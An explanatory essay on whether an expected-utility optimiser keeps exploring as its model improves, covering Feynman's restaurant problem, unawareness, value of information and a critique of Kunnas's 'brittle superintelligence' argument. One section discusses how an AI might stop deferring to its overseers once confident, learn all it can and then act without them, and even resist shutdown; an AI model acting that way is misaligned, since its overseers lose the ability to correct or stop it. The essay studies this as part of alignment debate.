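# Whether a pure optimiser keeps exploring for unknown unknowns as its model nears perfect accuracy

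## What an optimiser is and why it explores

In decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain, an optimiser is an agent that takes whichever action it expects to serve its goal best. The agent may be a person, a company or a computer program, as long as it has a goal, a set of available actions and a model, meaning a set of beliefs about what each action will lead to. Models start out incomplete, so an optimiser can benefit from trying something partly to find out what happens. But an agent that tries new things only because doing so helps its goal seems to have less reason to try them as its model gets better, and if it stops altogether, it may never find the dangers its model leaves out.

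### Expected utility

The usual way to make "expects to serve its goal best" precise is expected utility theory. A utility is a number that measures how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the action leads to it:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

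The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella. She thinks rain is 60 per cent likely. Carrying the umbrella keeps her dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 to her whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays fine. Taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If she thought rain was only 40 per cent likely, leaving it would have an expected utility of 6 and she would leave it, even though what she wants is the same. The sizes of the utilities matter too. If the three outcomes were worth 4, 2 and 8 instead, she would still rank them in the same order, but at a 60 per cent chance of rain leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

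A pure optimiser is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value for one fixed goal. It is an idealisation, since no real agent could calculate the expected value of every course of action open to it. There is also some dispute about whether ideal agents should choose this way. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the encyclopedia's companion entry on rival theories, calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists four challenges to it: infinite value, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Imprecise probabilities matter most for an agent that may face things it has never thought of, because it is hard to see what exact probability it should give them.

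### Exploring and exploiting

Exploitation means taking the action that looks best on present beliefs, ignoring anything the optimiser might learn from it. Exploration means giving up some immediate value to take an action for what it may reveal. A pure optimiser can do both, since an action's expected value includes the later benefits of any discovery it leads to.

In the late 1970s, the physicist Richard Feynman was at a Thai restaurant with his friend Ralph Leighton, who could not decide between his favourite dish, the ginger chicken, and something new. Feynman formulated the choice as a mathematical problem and solved it, but never published the solution. Christian, Russek and Griffiths (2026) deciphered his notes and proved him right in *Resolving Feynman's restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies*. In their version, a visitor chooses between restaurants for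 a fixed number of nights. Each restaurant's quality is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and she learns it only by eating there. She can always return to a restaurant she has tried, and she wants the highest total quality over her stay. The best policy is to try a new restaurant each night until one she has tried beats a threshold of √n / (√n + 1), where n is the number of nights left, counting tonight, and then to eat there for the rest of her stay.

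Suppose the best place she has found so far scores 0.7. With 16 nights left the threshold is 0.8, so she should keep looking. Going back there every night would total 16 × 0.7 = 11.2. An untried restaurant scores 0.5 on average, so trying one tonight lowers her expected score for tonight. But she can then spend the other 15 nights at the better of the two places, which will average 0.745, and this brings her expected total to about 11.7. With four nights left, trying a new place gives an expected total of about 2.74, compared with a certain 2.8 for staying, so she should settle.

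The visitor in this problem explores less over time because she has fewer nights left. She knows the exact spread of restaurant quality from the first night, so this part of her model never improves. A fall in exploration therefore does not by itself show that better knowledge caused it.

Once she settles, she stays settled, because the threshold only goes down and she learns nothing about the other restaurants by eating at her favourite. This is lock-in, a permanent commitment to one method because nothing the agent still does could show it a better one. Lock-in is not a mistake in the problem as Feynman set it. In a real city, though, she would notice if her favourite lost its chef, since she eats there every night, but not if a better restaurant opened across the street.

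Most theories of learning have no final period. They give distant rewards less weight by multiplying a reward by a discount factor, a number below 1, for each period of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 100 that is ten periods away counts for about 35 today; with 0.99 it counts for about 90. Exploration gives up reward now for reward later, so the discount factor can determine whether it is worthwhile. For example, an experiment might give up 1 now and be certain to yield an improvement of 0.1 in every later period, forever. That improvement is worth only 0.9 today with a factor of 0.9, too little to justify the experiment, but 9.9 with a factor of 0.99.

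Feynman's problem also limits the harm exploration can do, since a bad restaurant spoils only one evening. Eating an unfamiliar mushroom can kill. A trap is an action whose harm nothing can later undo. An agent that explores in a world with traps may discover one by taking such an action, so more exploration is not automatically safer.

### Means and ends

So far the visitor has tried new restaurants only to eat better later. Her exploring has instrumental value, the worth something has only as a means to another goal. Terminal value is the worth something has for an agent as an end in itself. Philosophers more often call this "intrinsic value", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* describes as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake".

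The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates the distinction with a small decision system. A man can give his sister penicillin, in which case she survives with probability 0.9, or withhold it, in which case she survives with probability 0.3. Her survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0, so the system picks the penicillin. But penicillin has no utility of its own. Its value comes entirely from the belief that it cures pneumonia, and if the man came to believe that it causes pneumonia, he would fight to keep it away from her. Instrumental value depends on beliefs about fact, so if exploration is purely instrumental, its value depends on the belief that there is still something useful to find.

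You often can't tell from watching an agent explore which kind of value motivates it. Suppose a second visitor to the same city enjoys novelty for its own sake and counts a first visit to any restaurant as worth an extra 0.4. On the first night, both visitors behave identically. On the last night, the first visitor returns to a known restaurant worth 0.8, since an untried one is worth 0.5 on average. For the second visitor, an untried restaurant is worth 0.9 on average, so she tries one. She won't be able to use anything she learns there, but her choice isn't a mistake, because she values the novelty itself.

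Christian and colleagues gave 2,520 participants a version of the problem lasting 7, 14 or 28 nights and found that their thresholds fell roughly in a straight line as the remaining share of nights shrank. In the first few nights, though, people explored more than the straight line predicts. They may have had a taste for novelty or just been using a rough strategy, and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

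The second visitor is also maximising expected utility, because a pure optimiser's goal can include novelty. The dispute is about an agent whose goal does not include novelty, and even that agent might explore as a means to its goal. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* makes a similar point about an agent built only to maximise its reproductive fitness, which would eat even without a terminal value for eating, because eating serves fitness. The comparison is limited, though, because hunger comes back every day however much the agent has eaten, and it is not obvious that ignorance does.

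### Known and unknown unknowns

An agent can be ignorant in two different ways. It might know that a coin lands heads either half the time or four times in five, but not know which. The coin's bias is then a known unknown, meaning something that the agent is unsure about but its model includes. Before tossing the coin, the agent can give each hypothesis a probability, say 0.5 each, and this is its prior. After some tosses, it multiplies each prior probability by how likely that hypothesis made the results, then rescales so that the total is 1, which gives its posterior. Three heads in a row raise the probability of the four-in-five coin from 0.5 to about 0.8. More tosses will sharpen the posterior further, and the agent can estimate in advance roughly how much they will help.

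Now suppose the coin rolls down a drain. The agent had listed only heads and tails as outcomes. The drain was an unknown unknown, a possibility that the agent's model does not contain. No sequence of heads and tails would have shifted any probability towards it, because the updating rule only divides probability among the possibilities already listed. Economists and logicians call this condition unawareness. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) defines it using the agent's subjective state space, which is the set of ways the agent conceives the world might be. An agent is unaware of an event when the event cannot be described in terms of those states.

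Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, apply the idea to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. They credit the phrase "unknown unknowns" to Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary. They divide the situations a program might reach into an aware domain, where it knows that the situation exists but may still have to learn what it is worth, and an unaware domain, where it knows neither. Their example is a spacecraft whose controller has learned values only for its home planet, and which chooses an action from those values that happens to carry it off the planet. The controller could not have aimed for the unaware domain, because it had no entry for it. This makes "exploring for unknown unknowns" a slightly odd expression, since a program can act in ways that make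 it more likely to encounter something it has never conceived of, but it can't search for that thing specifically.

Being unaware of an event differs from giving it zero probability, although in both cases the event contributes nothing to the expected-utility sum. Someone who gives an event zero probability has considered it and ruled it out, whereas someone unaware of it has never considered it. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) captures this difference with the rule that an agent is aware of an event exactly when it is aware of the event's not happening. A probability of exactly zero also stays at zero under the updating rule whatever the evidence, but a person who hears of a danger for the first time may start to take it seriously.

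### Accuracy and confidence

Accuracy is how closely an agent's model matches the world. Confidence is how little uncertainty the model represents, whether or not the model is right. The two often rise together, so they are easy to confuse.

The coin shows how an agent can be confident but inaccurate. Suppose its true rate of heads is 60 per cent, which is neither of the two rates on the agent's list, and 100 tosses give 60 heads. The agent applies the updating rule without error and gives odds of more than 4,000 to 1 that the coin is fair, because a fair coin fits the results far better than a four-in-five coin does. More tosses at the same rate will make it surer. Someone who guesses 60 per cent on a hunch, and would drop the guess after a few surprising tosses, is accurate without being confident.

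Holliday gives a more realistic example. An investor believes he knows that a firm is profitable, but it is losing money and committing fraud to hide this. He may have done many checks, but he has never conceived of this sophisticated type of fraud, and if someone described it to him, he would realise that none of his checks had ruled it out. Under an older definition in economics, which Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini introduced in 1994, a person is unaware of something if he does not know it and does not know that he does not know it. By this definition, the investor is unaware of the firm's profitability, which is absurd because he has formed a view about it. Holliday's explanation seems better, which is that the investor is aware of profitability but wrong about it, perhaps partly because he is unaware of something else.

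How much a pure optimiser explores depends on its confidence in its model rather than the model's accuracy, because it uses its own probabilities to calculate what an experiment is worth. It can discover that its model is inaccurate only when an observation contradicts the model, and which observations it makes depends partly on whether it is still exploring. An optimiser that is confident in an inaccurate model may therefore see no value in another experiment, even one that would reveal the error.

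### The question

If an optimiser's goal gives exploration no value of its own, does the amount it explores fall to zero as its model improves, and does that leave it exposed to hazards it has not modelled? Elias Kunnas's self-published essay *The Brittle Superintelligence* answers yes to both questions, but the answers can differ. An agent might stop exploring and come to no harm because its world holds no further surprises. Another might keep tossing the coin forever to refine its estimate of the bias, yet remain exposed to a hazard it has never considered, such as the drain.

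## The argument that instrumental exploration decays to zero

### The paperclip maximiser

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, made an early version of the argument in an essay about boredom. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom*, dates the essay to 18 January 2009 and summarises its main claim that boredom is a subtle and important part of what humans value. People don't want to get bored with breathing or thinking, but they do want to get bored with replaying the same level of a video game, even if the shade of a few pixels changes. Yudkowsky thinks people want a steady supply of experiences that teach them something, and want it as an end in itself. Evolution may have given humans boredom because it made their ancestors explore, but people now seek novelty whether or not it helps them reproduce, just as they enjoy sex while using contraception.

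Yudkowsky contrasts humans with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Early on, it would put much of its resources into finding better ways to gather material and make paperclips. As the search yielded less, it would search less and produce more, repeating the best method it had found so far. Yudkowsky wonders whether people tolerate repetition better as they age because they have less time left to use a discovery. The visitor in Feynman's restaurant problem stops exploring for the same reason. The paperclip maximiser might have billions of years left, but Yudkowsky still expects its search to shrink because there is less left to find.

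For example, suppose the machine has 1,000 days and can spend each one on either research or production. The first day of research raises its daily output by 10 per cent, the second by 5 per cent, and so on, halving each time. Each day of research gives up a day of production, which is about 0.1 per cent of the total. The seventh day of research is worthwhile because it adds 0.16 per cent, but the eighth would add only 0.08 per cent. The machine therefore does research for seven days and makes paperclips for the other 993. If it had a million days, it would do research for only 17 of them.

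The result depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If the second day of research added half as much as the first, the third a third as much, the fourth a quarter and so on, the machine would spend about 9 per cent of its time on research, whether it had 1,000 days or a million. Yudkowsky assumes diminishing returns but doesn't say how fast they diminish.

Tim Tyler objected in the comments that boredom is a universal instrumental value. By boredom he meant a behavioural tendency to stop sampling the same part of a search space again and again. He argued that any agent that searches a large, mostly unexplored space efficiently will behave like this whatever its goal, since an agent that gets stuck repeating itself usually fails. According to Tyler, the paperclip maximiser stops getting bored only because Yudkowsky put it in a space that it had exhausted. In a recording that Tyler cited in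 July 2011, Yudkowsky answered that an ideal agent does solve the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, but in a way that leads to a future humans would find worthless. Tyler called this an assertion with hardly any argument. He added that exploring first and exploiting later makes little sense for an agent spreading through the galaxy, because experiments on that scale would take a very long time.

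They disagree mostly about how soon an agent would run out of things worth finding. Tyler's example of instrumental boredom is a gold-mining agent that never tires of digging holes but tires of unprofitable scientific research. So instrumental boredom can lead an agent to stop exploring as well as to start. The mining agent also has to judge whether the research is unprofitable, and it could be wrong.

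Yudkowsky describes the paperclip maximiser as maximally efficient and worries that its efficiency would produce nothing humans care about. He doesn't suggest that searching less would harm it. Kunnas expects a similar decline in exploration but thinks it would destroy the optimiser.

### Kunnas's argument

*The Brittle Superintelligence* carries no date, but it draws on Kunnas's *Aliveness* (2025), an 820-page self-published book that he describes as a theoretical synthesis still in need of empirical validation. His model is Thomas Kuhn's account of science in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Scientists who work within a successful framework keep refining it and treat results that don't fit as noise or as puzzles for later. The better the framework works, the less sense it makes for any of them to question it, until the misfits pile up into a crisis. Kunnas argues that the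 same thing happens to every agent that explores only as a means to its goal. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent keeps exploring only while the expected benefit of exploring exceeds the cost.
2. Exploring and maintaining a diversity of methods have a constant cost, C.
3. The expected benefit, B(u), depends on u, the agent's uncertainty about its environment, and shrinks to zero as u does.
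4. As the agent succeeds, its model improves, and this drives u towards zero.
5. Therefore B(u) eventually falls below C, and the agent cuts exploration.

The conclusion does follow from the premises. If B(u) were 100u and C were 2, for instance, the agent would stop exploring when u fell to 0.02. It would still have some uncertainty, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the agent knowing everything.

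The premise of a constant cost is questionable. Testing a new alloy costs about the same whether an optimiser runs one factory or a thousand, but an improvement is worth a thousand times as much to the optimiser with a thousand factories. If the number of factories doubles every time u halves, the expected benefit of a test never falls. Diversity is different, because an optimiser that runs a tenth of its factories on a second-best method loses more paperclips the more factories it has. A growing optimiser might therefore have a lasting reason to run tests but no lasting reason to keep using its older methods. Kunnas combines testing and diversity into one cost, which hides this difference.

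He describes three kinds of damage. The optimiser loses its ability to explore, because it has moved all its resources into exploitation. It also drops its alternative methods. If one of ten is 0.01 per cent more efficient than the others, keeping the other nine looks wasteful, especially once the optimiser controls enough of its environment to make that environment predictable. Finally, it destroys other agents, which it regards as raw material, and so loses the chance to learn from them. When something then happens that its model left out, it has nothing to fall back on and collapses.

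Kunnas concludes that a stable paperclip maximiser is a myth, though an unstable one might wreck the Earth's biosphere before it failed. He doesn't know how long the process would take and gives a range from days to centuries. He also argues that an optimiser would never rewrite its own goal to include exploration, and that adding exploration as one weighted term wouldn't be enough. He therefore recommends building several agents under common rules.

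The step from cutting exploration to collapse needs more support than he gives it. An optimiser that has stopped exploring still sees the results of its actions. If paperclip output drops and its model can't explain why, u rises again, B(u) rises with it, and exploring may become worthwhile again. In Kuhn's account, scientists can dismiss such results for decades, but an agent that updates its probabilities properly has no career reason to do so and should take them seriously, at least if its model includes some explanation that fits them better.

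The optimiser collapses, then, only if the first sign of trouble is fatal or it has already thrown away what it needs to respond. The second possibility depends on what it threw away. The plans for an old manufacturing method take almost no resources to store, so even a small chance of needing them would justify keeping them. An ecosystem or a civilisation can't be stored, and an optimiser that destroyed one could not study it later. This makes Kunnas's point about other agents stronger than his point about discarded methods.

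He also lists things that would prove him wrong. One is a mathematical proof that a single-goal optimiser can reach a stable equilibrium in which its exploration budget stays positive as u goes to zero. Another is a proof that such an optimiser can rationally keep exploring for unknown unknowns forever without valuing exploration as an end. A third is a real AI system that stays coherent and keeps its diversity of methods under prolonged pressure. He also predicts that language models trained further on narrow tasks will try fewer kinds of solution.

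Nobody who accepts all of Kunnas's premises could meet the first of these conditions, because the premises guarantee that B(u) falls below C. A critic has to reject a premise, for example by showing that the stakes grow as fast as u shrinks, or that u stops falling before B(u) drops below C. Kunnas also asks for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. This is an odd requirement when one optimiser faces an environment that has no strategy. It would be enough to show that the optimiser's best policy never stops exploring.

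### A certain gain or a small chance of a larger one

In Kunnas's example, the optimiser can stick to its current methods and make 10^50 paperclips for certain, or search for unknown unknowns. The search has a 0.01 per cent chance of leading to 10^100 paperclips and a 99.99 per cent chance of wasting the resources. Kunnas says the certain gain is the better choice "under any reasonable discounting".

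This is wrong for a pure optimiser that values every paperclip equally. The search has an expected yield of 0.0001 × 10^100 = 10^96 paperclips, which is 10^46 times as many as the certain option, so the optimiser would search. It would prefer the certain gain only if the search's chance of success were below 1 in 10^50.

Discounting could reverse the choice if the larger gain came much later. The extra delay would have to be about 10,500 years with a discount factor of 0.99 per year, or about 1,000 years with a factor of 0.9. Such delays are possible for an agent that operates across a galaxy, but the optimiser would then refuse to search because of its discount rate, however good its model is. Kunnas says that the trap doesn't depend on short-sightedness and would catch an agent with an infinite time horizon, so he can't rely heavily on discounting.

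The optimiser could also choose the certain gain if extra paperclips matter less and less to it. Suppose the utility of n paperclips is n / (n + 10^50), which never reaches 1. The certain 10^50 paperclips have a utility of 0.5, while the search has an expected utility of at most 0.0001. More generally, if having no paperclips is worth 0 and utility has an upper limit, the optimiser will refuse the search whenever 10^50 paperclips give it more than one ten-thousandth of the maximum. It might refuse even without a limit. For example, if utility rises by 1 each time the number of paperclips is multiplied by ten, the certain option is worth about 50 and the search about 0.01.

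However, none of these versions shows that exploration decays. The numbers in the example stay the same, so an optimiser that doesn't search today wouldn't have searched on its first day either, when its model was at its worst. An optimiser that does search will keep searching unless its searches change its estimate of the odds.

Repeated failures would probably end the search, which supports Kunnas's argument. Suppose each search has a 50 per cent chance of finding a better method if one exists. Each failure then roughly halves the chance that the next search will succeed. After 153 failures in a row, the chance has fallen from 1 in 10,000 to less than 1 in 10^50, and even the optimiser that values every paperclip equally gives up. Large stakes therefore don't keep an optimiser exploring for long if its searches keep failing. But this optimiser had considered the possibility of a better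 method from the start, so the possibility was a known unknown.

Another problem is that the example is about missing an opportunity, whereas Kunnas's conclusion is about being destroyed by a hazard. By making the 10^50 paperclips certain, he assumes that exploitation is safe. An optimiser exposed to a hazard outside its model isn't certain to get 10^50 paperclips, even if it believes it is. If it suspected the hazard at all, its choice could change. Suppose the optimiser with the limited utility thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of a failure that would leave it with nothing, and that a check using up 0.1 per cent of its output would catch the failure in time. Running the check raises its expected utility from 0.495 to about 0.4997, so it would do so, even though it turns down a 0.01 per cent chance of 10^100 paperclips. Kunnas would answer that the optimiser can't put a probability on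 a hazard it has never conceived of, but that is a separate claim from the one his numbers are supposed to illustrate.

### Two meanings of "uncertainty goes to zero"

Kunnas begins his derivation with a model that becomes more accurate and infers a fall in "perceived uncertainty". He also gives his main refutation condition twice, once for u going to zero and once for the model's accuracy approaching perfection, and seems to regard these as the same thing. But an agent can become more confident without becoming more accurate, like the one that grew increasingly sure that a biased coin was fair. Premise 3 requires the agent to be confident, but the threat of collapse exists only if the model is inaccurate, because a hazard that the model leaves out is an error in the model.

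Suppose the optimiser's model becomes complete, so that it contains every possibility and gives each one the right probability. The optimiser may then stop exploring, but no unmodelled hazard remains. It might still suffer from bad luck, or from a danger it knows about and can't prevent, but more exploration wouldn't help with either. A complete model also has to cover how the world might change. Kunnas compares the optimiser to a dinosaur perfectly adapted to a world that an asteroid is about to hit. The dinosaur's model of its surroundings might have been excellent, but it was incomplete if it left out asteroids.

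If the optimiser is instead confident in a model that leaves something out, it will stop exploring and be exposed to whatever is missing, so both halves of Kunnas's conclusion hold. But its mistaken beliefs are the cause. An optimiser with the same goal and more doubt about its model might have kept testing without valuing testing as an end in itself. This case therefore shows that instrumental exploration depends on how well the agent judges its own ignorance, not that it always fails.

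An intermediate case suits Kunnas better. People often measure a model's accuracy by how often its predictions come true, and a model can score very well while leaving out the one event that matters. Suppose a fatal accident has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening on any given day, and the optimiser's model doesn't include it. The model is then right on 99.999 per cent of days. The optimiser has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through its first 10,000 days without seeing anything to contradict the model, and almost no chance of getting through a million. The model could keep improving its predictions for ordinary days, and its measured accuracy could get very close to 100 per cent, while it still left out the accident.

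Kunnas can therefore say that the hazard remains even as accuracy rises and the optimiser's confidence justifiably rises with it, but only if he gives up the idea that the model approaches reality in every respect. He also needs a kind of exploration that would have revealed the risk of the accident without causing it. If the only way to discover that a reactor can explode is to run it in the way that makes it explode, an optimiser that explores more will cause the explosion sooner.

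The optimiser can't tell which of these cases it is in, because a complete model and a confident but incomplete one might give the same predictions every day until the accident. Kunnas denies that always keeping some doubt would help, since he thinks no agent can calculate how much to search for things outside its own concepts. If he is right, the problem is what an agent can have beliefs about, and the argument depends much less on his four premises than he suggests.

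### The same problem in learning what people want

A similar argument appears in the debate about how to make AI systems accept correction from humans. Suppose a household robot tries to do what its owner wants, and estimates a 60 per cent chance that she wants an old hedge removed. Removing the hedge is worth 10 if she does and −10 if she doesn't, and leaving it is worth 0. If the robot removes it without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits for her to approve or stop it, and the delay reduces the value by 1, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, so it waits. But if watching her had made it 95 per cent sure, removing the hedge at once would be worth 9 and waiting only 8.5, so it would remove the hedge without asking.

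The benefit of waiting is 10 times the probability that the robot is wrong about her wishes, and the robot waits only if this exceeds the loss of 1 from waiting. This is the same comparison as between B(u) and C. The robot defers only because it is unsure, and it stops deferring once it is more than 90 per cent sure.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the wider dispute between Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, and an AI alignment group at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. One proposal is to build an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences but starts out unsure what they are. If people moved to shut it down, it would have a reason to let them, because they presumably know something about its goal that it doesn't. Yudkowsky objects that the AI could do better by learning everything people's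 behaviour can teach it about its goal, and then pursuing that goal without them. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that foresaw this might even resist being shut down today, so that it would still be running when it had finished learning.

Making the AI's uncertainty permanent, so that nothing it sees could ever settle what people want, doesn't fix the problem if people's behaviour gives it no information about its goal. The AI then has no reason to pay attention when people try to stop it, and will just pick whatever does best on average across the goals it considers possible. Similarly, if the owner's answers are unrelated to her wishes, the robot could be only 60 per cent sure about the hedge and still have no reason to wait, because waiting would reduce its payoff by 1 and it would learn nothing.

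This also affects Kunnas's third premise. The benefit of exploration depends on how much of the agent's uncertainty an observation could remove and whether removing it would change what the agent does. An optimiser might be very unsure about something and rightly decline to investigate it because no experiment it could run would resolve that uncertainty. So exploration can stop long before u is close to zero.

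An optimiser can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose makers believe they have programmed it to optimise human preferences. It plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It isn't quite sure what that colour is, so it has something to learn from people, but it has no doubts about the paperclips. Asking everyone on Earth about colours would make it more confident without correcting its mistake about the paperclips.

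Kunnas applies his argument to AI systems that learn human values. He imagines one that predicts people's responses with 99.9 per cent accuracy, decides that further study is a waste and keeps enforcing the values of 2025 after people's values have changed. Continued observation would help in this case, because it would show the system that people no longer behave as it predicts.

Valuing exploration for its own sake might not help in Yudkowsky's case, where the AI has already taken in all the evidence it could reasonably get. The AI still ends up with the wrong goal because its designers gave it the wrong rule for inferring its goal from human behaviour. An AI that valued exploration might keep collecting evidence forever, but it would interpret all of it by the same rule.

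## What exploration is worth to an optimiser

### The value of information

Decision theory has a standard way to calculate the benefit that Kunnas calls B(u). The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after an observation instead of before it:

VOI = [Σ P(e) × EU(best action given e)] − EU(best action now), where the sum covers every possible result e.

The walker with the umbrella thinks rain is 60 per cent likely. If she decides now, the best she can expect is 5. Suppose she could first look at a perfect forecast. If it predicted rain (probability 0.6), she would take the umbrella and get 5. If it predicted fine weather (probability 0.4), she would leave the umbrella at home and get 10. Her expected utility would be 7, so the forecast is worth 2 to her. A forecast that is right only 80 per cent of the time would predict fine weather 44 per cent of the time. Leaving the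 umbrella at home on those days would get her about 7.3 on average instead of 5, so this forecast is worth 1.

If she is already 95 per cent sure of rain, the perfect forecast is worth only 0.25 and the 80 per cent forecast is worth nothing. Even if the latter predicted fine weather, she would still think rain about 83 per cent likely and take the umbrella. This forecast becomes worthless to her once she is more than 80 per cent sure of rain, even though she is still unsure.

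The value of information shrinks in this way whenever the posterior concentrates, meaning that nearly all of the agent's probability falls on a few possibilities that favour the same action. A perfect forecast is worth the probability that her present choice is wrong multiplied by the loss from that mistake, here 0.05 × 5. If the possible loss has a limit, this value goes to zero as the probability she assigns to a mistake does.

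### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility. Torsell (2024) sets out the proof and its history in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone betting on a horse could estimate its chances from only the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from everything she knows about the race. Ayer asked why the second estimate is a better guide if each correctly reflects the evidence it uses.

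The proof is easiest to follow with the walker's numbers. For each action and each result of the perfect forecast, multiply the probability of the result by the utility of the action given that result:

| | Forecast of rain | Forecast of fine weather | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If she decides now, she has to choose one row and gets its total, which is at most 5. If she decides after the forecast, she can choose the larger number in each column, which gives 3 + 4 = 7. Choosing column by column never gives less than choosing a single row, because she can choose the same row every time. It gives more unless one row is best in every column, in which case no forecast would change her choice.

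Before Good, Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published, and Leonard Savage had published a proof in 1954. Torsell argues that historians have overlooked the logician Janina Hosiasson, who showed in 1931 that a person making a series of bets can expect to gain at least as much with more evidence as with less.

The proof assumes that the observation is free, that the agent updates its probabilities correctly and then acts on them, and that making the observation doesn't change what the actions lead to. Opening a sealed jar to see whether the food has kept breaks the last assumption, because opening it lets the food spoil. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted claim "clearly false" and examines what the proof presupposes.

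Good's theorem also requires precise probabilities. Some agents might only be able to say that the chance of rain is between 30 and 70 per cent. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't extend to such agents under the plausible existing theories of how they should choose. An optimiser with hardly any basis for judging something might therefore lack even Good's guarantee.

The theorem gives an optimiser with precise probabilities a reason to keep reading any instrument it can read without giving anything up, but that reason doesn't extend to exploration, which by definition requires giving something up.

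### Testing for a hidden defect

Suppose an optimiser has a production method that contains a hidden defect with probability 0.1. It can test the method before using it. Each test costs 1 and has a 50 per cent chance of finding the defect if there is one. If a test finds the defect, the optimiser can switch to another method at no cost. If the optimiser misses the defect, it loses 1,000,000.

The first test has a 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 chance of preventing the loss, so it is worth 50,000. After a clean test, the optimiser's probability of a defect roughly halves, and so does the value of the next test.

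| Clean tests so far | Probability of a defect | Value of the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 0.053 | 26,316 |
| 5 | 0.0035 | 1,730 |
| 10 | 0.00011 | 54 |
| 15 | 0.0000034 | 1.70 |
| 16 | 0.0000017 | 0.85 |

The optimiser runs the sixteenth test, because it is worth 1.70 and costs 1, but not the seventeenth. When it stops, there is, by its own estimate, about a 1.7 in a million chance that the method is defective. Of a million optimisers in the same position, about 100,000 would have a defective method, and 16 tests would catch the defect in all but one or two of them. This fits Kunnas's first three premises exactly, but it is hardly reckless.

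Each tenfold increase in the possible loss adds only three or four tests, because the chance of an undiscovered defect halves with every clean test, and halving it three or four times divides it by about ten. The optimiser would run 20 tests if the loss were 10,000,000, 23 if it were 100,000,000, and 36 if it were a trillion. It would keep testing for ever only if the possible loss doubled after every clean test.

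The example assumes that the optimiser knows how good its test is. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the test cannot detect this kind of defect at all. The optimiser still stops after 16 tests, since another test of the same kind is still not worth its cost. But the probability of a defect is now about 1 in 9,000, almost entirely because the test may be unable to detect it. A different test, also costing 1 and with a 50 per cent chance of finding the defect, would be worth about 56. The optimiser therefore has an instrumental reason to vary its tests, but only if it has thought of the possibility that a test cannot detect the defect.

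### Thinking instead of testing

An optimiser can also learn by analysing the design of its method, rereading old records or running a simulation, and some of this will use fewer resources than a physical test. Suppose a study of the blueprints lowers the optimiser's estimated probability of a defect from 0.1 to 0.001. The optimiser then needs nine clean tests instead of 16.

The study could replace all 16 tests only if it brought the probability of a defect below 2 in a million, because above that the first test is worth more than it costs. This is hard to do by thought alone, because an analysis is only as reliable as its assumptions. Suppose the analysis would rule out a defect completely if its assumptions were right, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they are wrong and it provides no evidence about the defect. The probability of a defect is then still 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.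 At that probability the first physical test is worth about 50, so the optimiser should run it.

Simulation has the same limit. It works out what follows from a model, which can be very useful when the model is right but too complicated to reason about directly. But if the model has the wrong melting point for an alloy, a million simulated furnace runs will all use that wrong value. A more intelligent optimiser could need far fewer real trials, because it would choose them better and learn more from each. It would still need to observe the world to find out whether its starting assumptions were true.

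### Random and instrumental exploration

Programs that learn by trial and error don't always work out what a trial is worth. A common rule in reinforcement learning is to choose the action that looks best most of the time and a random action in, say, 5 per cent of rounds. If the optimiser with the defective method similarly ran tests at random on 5 per cent of days, it would take 320 days on average to run its first 16 tests, and it might suffer the loss of 1,000,000 in the meantime. It would then keep testing about every 20 days, at a cost of 1 each time, long after the tests had stopped being worthwhile.

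A good argument for making exploration instrumental is that the agent needs a goal to decide when to test and when to stop, because it has to weigh what a test might reveal against the test's drawbacks. Random exploration is simpler and doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, which is an advantage if that judgement is bad. But it puts as much effort into questions that don't matter as into ones that do.

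Instrumental exploration also has a weakness that better calculation won't fix. The agent looks for whatever helps it achieve the goal it has, which might not be the goal its designers wanted. Suppose they want a warehouse robot to deliver urgent parcels, but it has learned to deliver red parcels because all the urgent ones in its training were red. In a new warehouse, it may explore the aisles efficiently to find red parcels. It has no reason to find out whether they are still the urgent ones, because the answer wouldn't help it deliver red parcels. A robot that was unsure which goal its designers meant would have a reason to find out, like the household robot that waited for its owner's verdict on the hedge.

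### Stopping or just becoming rare

The optimiser in the testing example stops exploring after a finite number of trials. Exploration can also decay in a weaker sense, where it never stops but makes up a shrinking share of what the agent does. Both are ways of "going to zero" and are easy to confuse.

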